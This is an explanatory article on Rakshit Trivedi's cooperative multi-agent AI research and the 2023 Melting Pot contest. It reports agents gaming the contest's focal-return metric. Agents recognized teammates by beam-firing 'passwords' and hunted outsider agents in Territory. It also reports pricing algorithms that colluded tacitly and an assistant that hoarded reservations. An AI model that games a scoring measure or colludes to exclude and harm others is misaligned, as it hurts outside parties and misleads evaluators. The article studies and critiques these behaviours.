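# Rakshit Trivedi on cooperative multi-agent AI and the Melting Pot contest

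## Who Rakshit Trivedi is and the problem of cooperation among learning agents

Rakshit Trivedi is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems that learn from experience can cooperate with one another and with people when their interests partly conflict. Trivedi did most of this work as a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its recurring claim is that AI systems don't become cooperative just by becoming more capable. A system that trains in a world that never reacts to it may become very good at tasks and still do badly once it shares that world with others who adapt. Nearly all of this work is joint, so "Trivedi argues" usually means that Trivedi and several co-authors argue it.

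Trivedi took a PhD at the Georgia Institute of Technology under Hongyuan Zha. Trivedi's dissertation, *Learning dynamic processes over graphs* (2020), is about how networks form and change. Much of it is machine learning without any strategic element, such as matching records of the same entity across several databases, or predicting which link will form next and when. But in the last part, Trivedi treats whoever forms the links as players in a game and tries to infer from network data what each stands to gain. Trivedi's interest in conflicting motives seems to start about here.

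At MIT, Trivedi joined the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell heads and which works on making AI safer and more useful to society. Trivedi's personal website lists the main collaborators outside MIT as David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard; Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins; and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. With Leibo, Hadfield-Menell and others, Trivedi organized the 2023 Melting Pot contest at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. In December 2024, Trivedi co-organized a successor for language models, the Concordia contest, and co-presented a NeurIPS tutorial on alignment in humans and machines. Trivedi also wrote an essay on AI agents and democratic norms with Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The MIT post appears to have ended since. *Solipsistic Superintelligence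 is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), by Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, lists Trivedi as an independent researcher in California, though still with an MIT email address.

The titles of two invited talks that Trivedi gave alone show the change of subject, from "Learning from Interactions in Networked Systems" at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2022 to "Foundations for Learning in Multi-agent Ecosystems: Modeling, Imitation and Equilibria" at the University of Southern California in April 2023. Trivedi writes on the website that the world is "inherently a multi-agent ecosystem", in which success depends on handling interactions and relationships. Trivedi concludes that AI systems need collective intelligence, the capability that lets human societies cooperate and coordinate. This is more a statement of belief than an argument, and the argument for it depends on some facts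 about how learning agents work.

### One learner, then several

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its world, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and finds itself in a new state. Over many trials, without being shown the right actions, it adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to increase its total reward. The standard model, the Markov decision process, has five parts: the possible states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities P (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), the reward R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to find the policy π with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

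P and R are fixed in this model. That is reasonable for a robot arm learning to lift a block, since the block will behave tomorrow as it did today. But when a second agent is also learning, the result of the first agent's action depends on what the second one does, and the second is revising its own policy at the same time, partly in response to the first. Trivedi and colleagues write this as P_π(s′|s,a) ≠ P(s′|s,a). Even if the laws of physics stay the same, the probability of getting from state s to state s′ by action a now depends on the policy π, because other agents have observed that policy and reacted to it.

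The fitting model is then a Markov game, in which each player has its own actions and rewards and the next state depends on all the players' actions. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in such a shared world by trial, error and reward. One player's best policy depends on the policies of the others, so "the best policy" is not defined by itself. Game theorists instead look for an equilibrium, which is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

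### Mixed motives and social dilemmas

The difficulty depends on how the players' goals relate. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished games of pure conflict, games of pure common interest, and mixed-motive games, where goals partly agree and partly clash. Chess and Go, where AI had early successes, are games of pure conflict. In a two-player game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so an agent can train against copies of itself and then play strangers with some confidence. Mixed-motive games offer no such guarantee, and agents that trained together may settle on a convention that works well among themselves but fails with anyone else.

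A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player can gain by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates. In the tutorial *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, which Trivedi co-presented, Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues (2024) gave the usual two-player version. A player's payoff is R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, and players are tempted to defect by greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. Three classic games cover these combinations.

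| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | both |

The same structure appears in larger groups. Suppose four players have 10 each, and each can put the 10 into a common pot or keep it. A banker doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If all contribute, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player ends with 20. If one holds back, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each player receives 15. The free-rider also still has the original 10, and so ends with 25 while the others end with 15. If nobody contributes, each ends with 10.

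All four players would end with 20 if everyone contributed, but each does better by holding back, because each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the payer. If k of the other three contribute, a player who also contributes ends with 5k + 5, and a player who doesn't ends with 5k + 10. Keeping the money is better by 5 whatever k is, so insight into the other players doesn't change the best choice. If all four reason this way, they end with 10 each. This conflict between individual and group interest exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 but below the number of players. If the banker multiplied the pot by five, each player would get back more than they put in from their own contribution alone.

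Learning agents fall into such traps without being told to. The tutorial's example is a simulated orchard that Julien Perolat, Leibo and others built in 2017, where apples grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. Agents that moved at random did tolerably well, but training made them worse because each one learned to pick faster and together they stripped the trees. Language models can fall into these traps too. The EuroSafeAI Lab at the University of Toronto ran 15 leading models through 2,009 scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) and found that they reached the best outcome for the group in 62% of all cases and 44% of pure prisoner's dilemmas. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the models failed to understand the game, because textbook game theory recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once.

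People do get out of social dilemmas, sometimes through selection without any designer. One optimistic view is that AI will do the same, because users and regulators will drop systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this kind of selection works under particular conditions: the same partners meet repeatedly and can recognize each other, reputations last, others can punish, and all of this happens before the damage accumulates. AI systems often deal anonymously or through intermediaries. Their developers can retrain them overnight, or deploy them through shell companies that hide who is responsible. This seems right about the present, but it also suggests giving AI agents identities and track records, a remedy that doesn't obviously require building the agents differently.

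### The argument against "solipsistic" AI

The 2026 paper extends the point from games to AI research as a whole. Solipsism is the belief that one's own mind is the only one. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues had already used the word in *Melting Pot Contest* (2023), which offered multi-agent research as a complement to "the solipsistic view of other approaches". The 2026 paper is blunter and calls treating the world as a fixed source of feedback a "category error".

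Trivedi and colleagues identify three assumptions in the usual way of building AI: that the world generates data regardless of what the system does, that deployment conditions match training conditions, and that the system is a lone optimizer, with other agents as objects to predict. Benchmarks and frozen reward models fit these assumptions because they stay the same as a model improves, whereas people, firms and rival algorithms change their behaviour in response. They call the resulting loss of performance the train-test-deploy gap. They think this kind of optimization undermines itself, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason others have to abandon the pattern.

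They illustrate this with a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants stand half empty. Hadfield and colleagues gave a simpler version in 2024, in which a user asks an assistant for a few dinner options and, while the user is in the shower, the assistant reserves a hundred tables, intending to cancel ninety-nine. The user is delighted, but available tables are a shared resource, like the common pot in the four-player game, and if everyone's assistant does this, restaurants stop taking reservations.

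The example shows why the authors don't think alignment, meaning getting an AI system to pursue the right objective, is enough. Each assistant did what its user wanted. The stories are invented, but the paper also cites real or near-real cases. These include the 2010 Flash Crash in the US stock market and a study by the economist Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

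The authors give two reasons why even a very clever system could not solve this problem by predicting how everyone will adapt and planning for it. First, the system could not know enough: no past data show how people respond to a system that has never existed, a forecast changes the behaviour it forecasts, and the number of possible joint responses becomes enormous. Second, open societies require that people can contest decisions that affect them, and they would have no chance to contest an outcome imposed by a machine, even one that predicted perfectly.

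The second answer is stronger. On the first, research on "performative prediction", meaning predictions that alter their own target, has shown that under some conditions a predictor can settle on a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it. Reflexivity makes prediction harder but not always impossible. In the limiting case, the paper's solipsistic superintelligence can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment, so it is close to true by definition that such a system would cooperate badly. The main dispute is whether the systems that laboratories are building resemble it, given that language models learn from text full of bargaining and betrayal, and that developers keep retraining them on how users respond. The paper's likely reply is that retraining comes too late if society has already tipped into a bad arrangement that is hard to leave. That is possible,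 but it's an empirical claim about particular markets and institutions, and the paper argues it mostly by analogy.

They also use "cooperation" in an unusual sense, to mean the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. This definition fits the stag hunt, which has a good equilibrium and a bad one, better than the one-off four-player game, where the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep the money. Selecting a better equilibrium there first requires changing the game, by repeating it or penalizing free-riding, which is one reason norms and institutions take up so much of Trivedi's later work.

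### Cooperative AI and its dual use

Trivedi works in cooperative AI, a field that Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues named and gave a research programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field covers tools for people, such as translation and reputation systems, as well as agents that act for themselves. They wanted more attention to mixed motives, where interests only partly align, because much earlier research had assumed that all agents shared the same goals.

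They sorted the necessary abilities under four headings and illustrated them with road traffic. A self-driving car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and communication to read a police officer's wave. It needs commitment because a driver may let another car cut in only if that car can credibly promise to keep moving across. Traffic as a whole needs institutions, such as a well-designed congestion charge. In 2021 Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and four others made the case to a wider audience in *Nature*. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarized it as a call to build systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action instead of autonomous systems, which developers typically put to work in non-social environments. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, the commentary also called for AI researchers to work with psychologists,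 lawyers, historians and economists who already study cooperation.

Trivedi and colleagues depart from this programme in one respect: they deny that cooperation is an extra capability developers can add to a model. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since Leibo co-wrote both papers and the 2020 list already included institutions.

Dafoe and colleagues also warned that people can use cooperative competence to exclude others, that some cooperative abilities are close to coercive ones, and that it may be hard to keep an agent from learning the coercive ones along with the cooperative ones. For example, an agent that can bind itself to a promise can bind itself to a threat by the same means. "I will let you in if you keep moving" has the same form as "I will ram you unless you yield". Understanding what another party fears losing can help an agent make a fair offer, but it can also help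 with blackmail. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation made risks the subject of its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), including Leibo, Parkes and Gillian Hadfield.

Exclusion is the more awkward problem because it can happen without malice or failure. The pricing algorithms in Calvano's simulated market had solved a social dilemma. Each seller would have gained by undercutting the others, but they all held back and so all earned more. This was a success for the sellers' joint welfare, but customers paid higher prices.

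## Learning agents' motives from observed networks, and changing their incentives

An outsider can usually see what a player does but not the player's payoffs. In two papers from the end of the PhD, Trivedi tried to infer payoffs from behaviour in networks, such as trade between countries or friendships in a club. This assumes that people and firms form links because the links are worth something to them.

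### Network formation games

In a network formation game, each player chooses whom to link with, and these choices together form the network. The classic version is Jackson and Wolinsky's *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996), in which a link needs the consent of both players but either can cut it alone. A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by cutting a link and no two unlinked players would both agree to add one. Economists still use this test; *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (2026) applies it to networks whose nodes can fail.

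One of their examples is about friendship. Jackson (2001) explains in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* that people in this example benefit from their friends, and somewhat less from friends of friends, but bear the cost of only their own direct links. Suppose there are three people, a direct link is worth 5 to each side, a friend of a friend is worth 2, and each link costs each side c.

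In a triangle, where all three people are linked to each other, each person gets 10 − 2c. Someone who cuts the link with one person still reaches them through the other, and so gets 5 + 2 − c = 7 − c, which is worse than keeping both links if c is below 3. In a star, one person is linked to two others who aren't linked to each other. The two at the ends get 7 − c each and would get 10 − 2c if they linked up, so they stay apart only if c is above 3. The person in the centre gets 5 − c from each link and cuts both if c is above 5.

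| Cost c to each side | Stable network | Network with the highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| below 3 | triangle | triangle |
| 3 to 5 | star | star |
| 5 to 6 | no links | star |
| above 6 | no links | no links |

When the cost is between 5 and 6, individual and group interests conflict. At a cost of 5.5, a star network would give the two ends 1.5 each and the centre −1, a total of 2, but the centre won't accept the loss, so everyone gets nothing. If each end paid the centre 0.75, all three would gain.

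Even in this tiny case, an observer who knows the values 5 and 2 but not c can infer only a range for c from the network. A triangle implies that c is below 3, and a star implies that it is between 3 and 5. If the observer doesn't know the two values either, a star implies only that c is less than the value of a direct friend and more than the difference in value between a direct friend and an indirect one.

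### GraphOpt: one objective for a whole network

In *GraphOpt*, Trivedi, Yang and Zha (2020) tried to automate this backward step without first writing down a formula for the payoffs. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

GraphOpt treats a network as if a single builder had put it together, one link at a time, to maximize one unknown objective. The only observation is the finished network. From it the program learns a reward function, which scores any partly built network, and a policy, which picks the next link. Training repeats a loop:

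1. The program starts with all the nodes and no links. A graph neural network, which describes each node by combining information from its neighbours, turns the current network into numbers.
2. The policy outputs two vectors, and the program links the two nodes whose descriptions match them best. The current reward function scores the result.
3. Every few steps, the program adjusts the policy to earn higher scores while keeping its choices fairly random, so that it goes on exploring.
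4. At the end of each round, the program adjusts the reward function so that the real network scores higher than the ones the policy built.

The program searches for the building procedure Π that minimizes F(G) − F(Π(V)) and the objective F that maximizes it, where G is the real network and V is its set of nodes. The last step of the loop needs examples of how the real network grew. The data don't contain these, so Trivedi and colleagues made up histories by adding the real links in random orders.

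To test whether a learned objective carries over from one network to another, they trained GraphOpt on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,995 papers, and then used its reward function to train a new policy on CiteSeer, another citation network. The real CiteSeer network has 3,501 triangles. The new policy built about 2,848, while the original policy, used without retraining, built 2,234. When GraphOpt rebuilt Cora-ML, its triangle count was off by 19%, against 40% for the best of four rival methods. It was slightly worse than specialized programs at predicting links that the researchers had hidden, scoring 93.5 on Cora-ML against 97.2 for a program called SEAL, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

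GraphOpt scored 94.4 on another test network, the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. Molecules have no motives, so a good fit is not evidence that anyone wanted the links. Trivedi and colleagues do not claim that it is. They call the objective they find "operationally equivalent" to the true mechanism, meaning that it produces similar networks, and they say that many different objectives could have produced the observed network.

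### MINE: players with their own payoffs

No one is in charge of a trade network, so a single builder is a poor model of one. Trivedi and Zha (2020), in *Learning Strategic Network Emergence Games*, therefore gave each player its own reward and let it see only its own neighbourhood. In their program, MINE, every player announces a vector at each step. The program links two players if their vectors are similar enough, which represents mutual consent, and otherwise removes any link between them.

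They also allowed for mistakes. In their model, a player chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(λu(a)), where u(a) is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how reliably the player picks the better option. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and if λ is very large, the player nearly always chooses the best action. When all players choose this way, given how the others choose, they are in a quantal response equilibrium.

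The learning loop resembles GraphOpt's and also starts from made-up histories. According to the *Appendix for Learning Strategic Network Emergence Games*, the players begin each round by building networks from scratch under their current policies. For each player, a classifier then learns to distinguish moves in the real network from moves by the policy. Part of this classifier becomes the new estimate of the player's reward, and the policies train on that estimate before the next round. The players share one set of reward parameters, so their payoffs differ only through their attributes and their place in the network.

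In one test, Trivedi and Zha trained five simulated players on a known payoff formula, taken from an earlier game-theoretic model of social networks, and used MINE to recover it. The correlation between learned and true rewards ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across the players and averaged 0.82.

Real networks have no known true payoff function to compare against, so the other checks are indirect. In a karate club with 34 members and two factions, MINE recovered between 72% and 81% of the links, depending on the group. Trivedi and Zha then swapped the leaders with followers without changing the network's shape. One leader's learned payoff fell from −132 to −221, so the reward function depended on more than shape. In an Australian bank branch, where the links show who confides in whom, tellers had high learned payoffs for links with other tellers and with service advisers one level up, but not with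 managers.

The trade network has 100 countries, with a link wherever trade exceeds a billion dollars in both directions. Trivedi and Zha learned a reward function from one group of countries and used it to train new policies on the rest. These policies recovered 81% of the links, compared with 87% when MINE trained directly on the second group and 62% when they reused the first group's policy unchanged. As with GraphOpt, the reward function transferred better than the policy, which is the best argument for learning one at all. For pure prediction, MINE ranked fourth of six methods on each of the trade network, a company's phone and text contacts, and co-authorship among physicists.

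### What a finished network leaves open

The test with five players is also less demanding than it looks, because the simulated players learned with the same inner algorithm that MINE uses to explain them. People may choose by some other rule. Even if the rule is right, it depends only on λu, the product of reliability and payoff. Players with twice the payoffs and half the reliability behave the same way, so we can't tell from the data how much people want something and how carefully they pursue it. A missing link is also ambiguous, since either side may have refused it, or the two may never have met.

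More computing power doesn't remove the problem. *The Calculation and Simulation of the Price of Anarchy* (2011) shows for one class of these games that infinitely many sets of link costs can make the same network stable. One set of payoffs can also make more than one network stable. If the friendship example has a fourth person, a contact three steps away is worth 1, and c is 3.5, then a star and a ring are both stable, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one forms.

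Seeing how people respond to a change would help. If three friends form a triangle, and a tax of 1 per link on each side turns it into a star, then c is below 3 but c + 1 is above 3, so c lies between 2 and 3.

Both papers are from 2020 and are no longer current. *Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games* (2022) addresses the converse problem of inferring a hidden network from its members' actions, and its method can't guarantee a unique answer either. *Strategic Negotiations in Endogenous Network Formation* (2024) studies players who act strategically while the network forms, and describes other work that tries to steer such games. Trivedi's own later papers on networks, as Trivedi lists them, are about generating graphs to specification and attacking models that learn from graphs.

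### Changing payoffs while agents learn

In the friendship example, a small payment to the centre was enough to rescue the star. Finding the right payment is harder when the players are learning agents, because they need time to react to it. Yang, Wang, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for this in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented at the AAMAS conference in 2022. In the introduction, they criticised a "solipsistic view" of AI, two years before the Melting Pot report used the phrase.

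Their designer is a neural network that observes the agents and sets rewards or taxes to raise a measure of social welfare. A reward given today changes what the agents do only after they have learned from it, so today's welfare can't show whether the reward was a good idea. The designer could in principle still learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, as the agents do, but this delay makes it difficult.

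Their method, MetaGrad, accounts for the delay. The agents play under the current incentives, update their policies and play again, and the designer measures welfare in the second round. If η stands for the designer's settings, θᵢ for agent i's updated policy and W for welfare, the chain rule gives dW/dη = Σᵢ (dθᵢ/dη)·(dW/dθᵢ). The first factor is how a small change in the incentives would have changed agent i's updated policy, and the second is how a small change in that policy would have changed welfare. The designer adjusts η in the direction that raises W, and the cycle repeats.

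The simplest test was a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if a certain number of others pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 for pulling it. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best possible total is about 26. Three agents earn 10 each, the two pullers lose 1 each, and the designer gives each puller slightly more than 1 as an incentive, which is also subtracted from the total. MetaGrad reached this optimum, and also the optimum of 40 with ten agents and five at the lever. A designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in one run out of eight, and that run had the same random seed as the researchers' search for good settings. The optimum is unfair, though. With five agents, three end with 10 each, while the two pullers end with almost nothing because the designer gives them only just enough to make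 them pull.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears away waste, and cleaning leaves less time for picking. With MetaGrad, one agent learned to clean in return for rewards while the other picked apples. With the ordinary designer, both agents stayed selfish and welfare stayed low.

The largest test was a simulated economy in which agents with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses. The designer set tax rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue went back to everyone in equal shares. Welfare was measured as productivity multiplied by equality. MetaGrad's taxes gave higher welfare than US federal rates or the ordinary designer. Compared with the federal rates, they produced less equality but more output, and even the less skilled agents earned more. These results come from four runs per method. When the agents had first trained without taxes, one of MetaGrad's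 runs collapsed late in training.

The same experiment showed how a designer can raise its target measure without producing a lasting improvement. Early in one run, MetaGrad taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes became nearly equal. Measured welfare rose sharply because output had not yet had time to fall. Then the agents learned that earning more brought them little benefit, and output crashed. It recovered after the tax rates adapted.

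MetaGrad also requires access to the agents' policies and update rules. No regulator has such access to people, or to most companies' software. Yang and colleagues suggest instead training stand-in models on the agents' observed behaviour, which again raises the problem of inference. Incentives also don't have to come from a central designer, since members of a group can punish one another.

### Inner speech as a guide to behaviour

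Trivedi returned to learning from behaviour with a 2022 paper on crowdsourcing human demonstrations and then work on imitation. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) want artificial stand-ins for people so that developers can test an AI system before it interacts with real people. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight in 2025.

The usual method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict a person's action a from the situation s. But people in the same situation do different things, so Trivedi and colleagues add a hidden variable m, the "inner speech" between seeing and acting. Different values of m can lead to different actions in the same situation: p(a|s) = ∫ p(a|s,m) p(m|s) dm.

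Nobody recorded what the demonstrators were thinking, so the program MIMIC uses GPT-4o to supply their inner speech. The model receives eight recordings at a time and describes what is distinctive about each, writing as the person acting. MIMIC turns these descriptions into vectors and trains two networks on them. One predicts actions from the situation and the inner speech, and the other generates inner speech from the last few moments of behaviour. When it runs, MIMIC produces new inner speech at regular intervals and acts on it. A user can also start it with a written description of the behaviour they want.

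When a robot arm had to align a box, success rose from 66% with plain cloning to 80%, or to 72% with settings that favoured variety. In the cooking game Overcooked, where two players must work together, the joint score with a model of a human player rose from 116 to 152 in a cramped kitchen.

These gains are clear, but they may not come from inferring what drives people. When the researchers replaced the inner speech with random vectors in the box task, the program did worse than MIMIC but still better than plain cloning, so some of the benefit may come from variation alone. They also tested whether MIMIC follows written descriptions, using descriptions from a vision-language model, and GPT-4o graded the match at around 4 out of 5. This shows control over behaviour, but it doesn't show that the descriptions capture anyone's real reasons, and Trivedi and colleagues don't claim to reproduce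 human thought.

The aim has also shifted since 2020. A payoff function can help predict what people will do when a tax or a new partner changes their situation, because researchers can train a new policy on it. Inner speech describes how someone is acting, so it gives less reason to expect that a model will respond correctly to a new incentive. MIMIC is also untested in groups of more than two.

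## The Melting Pot contest: testing cooperation with strangers

Researchers at DeepMind built Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds, to test whether agents that trained together can also cope with strangers. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explained the aim with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic. So the cars have to cope with human drivers, rival makes, and a road full of cars like themselves.

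In 2023 Trivedi and eight others turned part of the suite into a public contest. Most of them came from MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity. *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the foundation's official announcement, lists Trivedi first among the organizers. The contest ran on the platform AICrowd from the end of August to November and offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing credits.

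### How the test works

Melting Pot separates the physical part of a world (its map, objects and rules), called the substrate, from the players in it. The contest used this separation as follows:

1. A team could train its agents on a substrate for as long as it liked, so the physical world held no surprises in the test.
2. The team submitted these focal agents. For each scenario, the contest server drew a certain number of them and filled the remaining places with background agents, bots that the organizers had made and the focal agents had never met.
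3. They all played together. The focal agents could not retrain, and they could not send messages, though they could see what other players did nearby.
4. The server averaged the rewards of the focal agents.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the conventions of the others. A team did not know in advance how many of its agents would play, so a strategy that worked only with many of them or only with a few would lose points.

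The bots were easier to make than good focal agents, because the organizers could reward a bot directly for the behaviour they wanted. They then combined several learned behaviours with a short script. One such bot cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it.

### The four games

Three of the four games combine a shared interest with a temptation:

- In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour ripens faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group settles on one. But half the players get twice as much from red berries as from others, the other half prefer green, and planting takes time away from eating.
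- In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards from walls painted in their own colour. They can break into a neighbour's room, but broken walls are lost for good, and a player hit twice by a zapping beam is out for the rest of the game.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players collect green tokens, which stand for cooperating, or red ones, which stand for defecting. When two players interact, their collections determine the payoffs.

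The fourth game, Clean Up, is a seven-player version of the social dilemma in which MetaGrad got one agent to clean while the other picked apples. Players get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing beyond a certain level of pollution. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes players away from the orchard. Players can also zap each other, which removes the victim for 50 steps.

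*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes nine scenarios for Clean Up, and the right behaviour is different in almost every one. In one, three focal agents join four altruists that clean a great deal whether or not anyone helps. The focal agents do best, for the group as well as for themselves, by eating apples and leaving the cleaning to the altruists. In another, four focal agents join three bots that never clean, so the focal agents have to do all the cleaning and still get back to the orchard in time to eat. Some bots alternate between cleaning for 200 steps and eating for 200. Others clean only if they see two or three players already cleaning. In one scenario, two focal agents can prompt five of these conditional cleaners to start and then benefit from their work for the rest of the game.

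### What the ranking counted

The organizers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many other agents. They took social welfare to be the sum of all players' rewards:

w = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

The ranking used a different quantity, the focal return. If m of the N players are focal agents, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background agent, then

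focal return = (1/m) · Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ],

where E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected reward. The background agents' rewards drop out. The organizers tried to bring the two quantities together by choosing scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while promoting welfare. But an agent that can do both doesn't have to.

In Territory, agents can improve their ranking by attacking another player. A painted wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step, whoever the owner is. Suppose three players, two of them focal, own ten walls each. The focal return is 0.1 per step and the total is 0.3. If the two focal agents remove the third player and split its walls, the focal return rises to 0.15. The total, which is the organizers' own measure of welfare, stays at 0.3, so the attack can only be detected by looking at what happened to the third player.

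In 2021, Leibo and colleagues had proposed the background agents' average reward, and the inequality among those agents, as secondary measures of whether the tested agents harm others. Several of these researchers helped organize the contest, so it is a little surprising that the ranking left these measures out.

### Entries and scores

The contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. In their report on it, Trivedi and colleagues give these figures for the teams that submitted agents:

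| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the final, each team could enter up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted. A score of 1 matched the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*, and a score of 0 matched the worst.

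A third of the finalists beat the best baseline, which is a meaningful result, but that baseline was not very hard to beat. Agapiou and colleagues had trained the baselines with standard methods, without careful tuning, and warned readers not to treat the scores as definitive. In Clean Up, only the baselines trained with rewards shared among all agents did significantly better than random play.

Teams also had some exposure to the held-out scenarios before the final test. During the ten-day practice phase, they received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, though they never saw the bots' code. The organizers later concluded that the rest may have been more similar to the public scenarios than they had expected.

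### How the winning agents recognized one another

The winning team, Marlshmallows, did no training and instead wrote a separate set of rules for its agents to follow in each game. AICrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* allowed this, since they left the design of agents to the teams. Agapiou and colleagues had defended this kind of freedom, arguing that a rigorous test makes restrictions on training unnecessary.

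The server drew agents at random, so the team couldn't fix their roles before a game of Clean Up. Instead, the agents assign roles during the game by first walking to the west wall and lining up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the game. A cleaner leaves to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen enough other players in the water (two for the first cleaner, three for the second). It returns when it has seen no apples for three steps.

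The Territory rules are more hostile. Agents running the same code all begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing their paint beams, so a neighbour that doesn't must be an outsider. The agents then claim unpainted walls and outsiders' walls, and from step 70 they also break through walls to find more. They hunt any outsider they can reach, staying out of range of its beam and taking advantage of the delay before it can fire again.

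An agent can usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so the team added a password. When two players first come into view of each other, each must fire its paint beam. An agent classifies any player it sees fire more than eight times as an outsider, because a teammate would fire only once for each of the eight other players.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the team's agents had no such signal and preferred the red tokens, so they tended to defect against everyone, including each other. The winning entry did worst at this game among the eight that Trivedi and colleagues profiled.

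Other teams had similar ideas. Agents from the team rookie, which did use a trained neural network, recognized each other in Territory by painting only certain walls first. The team monkey_king had its agents form a line in Clean Up by step 30. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else, but ran out of time to build it. The scoring rule probably led these teams to look independently for ways to tell teammates from strangers.

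In one Territory game that Trivedi and colleagues describe, this led two focal agents to kill the only background agent and share the territory between them. The two cooperated well with each other, but they did so by excluding the third. It is a very simple case of the problem of exclusion that Dafoe and colleagues had warned about in 2020.

In a milder example from Clean Up, focal agents lined up to identify each other, got a reciprocating bot to start cleaning the river, and then left to eat. The organizers didn't consider this necessarily antisocial, which seems fair because apples kept growing.

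### The organizers' three lessons

The videos fitted a wider pattern. Teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, and the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. The organizers drew three lessons:

1. Hand-written rules overfitted to the focal return more than trained agents did. The organizers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't allowed for people who would write the exploit themselves.
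2. Ranking teams on each game separately would have kept anyone from winning on the strength of only a few.
3. Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than one measure of focal reward.

The first lesson probably gives machine learning too much credit. The team Tess-v1 trained its agents, and in Territory it gave them a reward of 1 for killing another agent and 0.75 for capturing a wall. A trained agent pursues whatever reward its designers choose, and designers who want to win will choose one that helps their ranking. The third lesson addresses this problem more directly, if at least one of the measures covers how the background agents fare.

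### Inferring abilities from scores

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the abilities behind the entries' scores, because an average score can't show why an entry did well. Trivedi and Leibo were co-authors.

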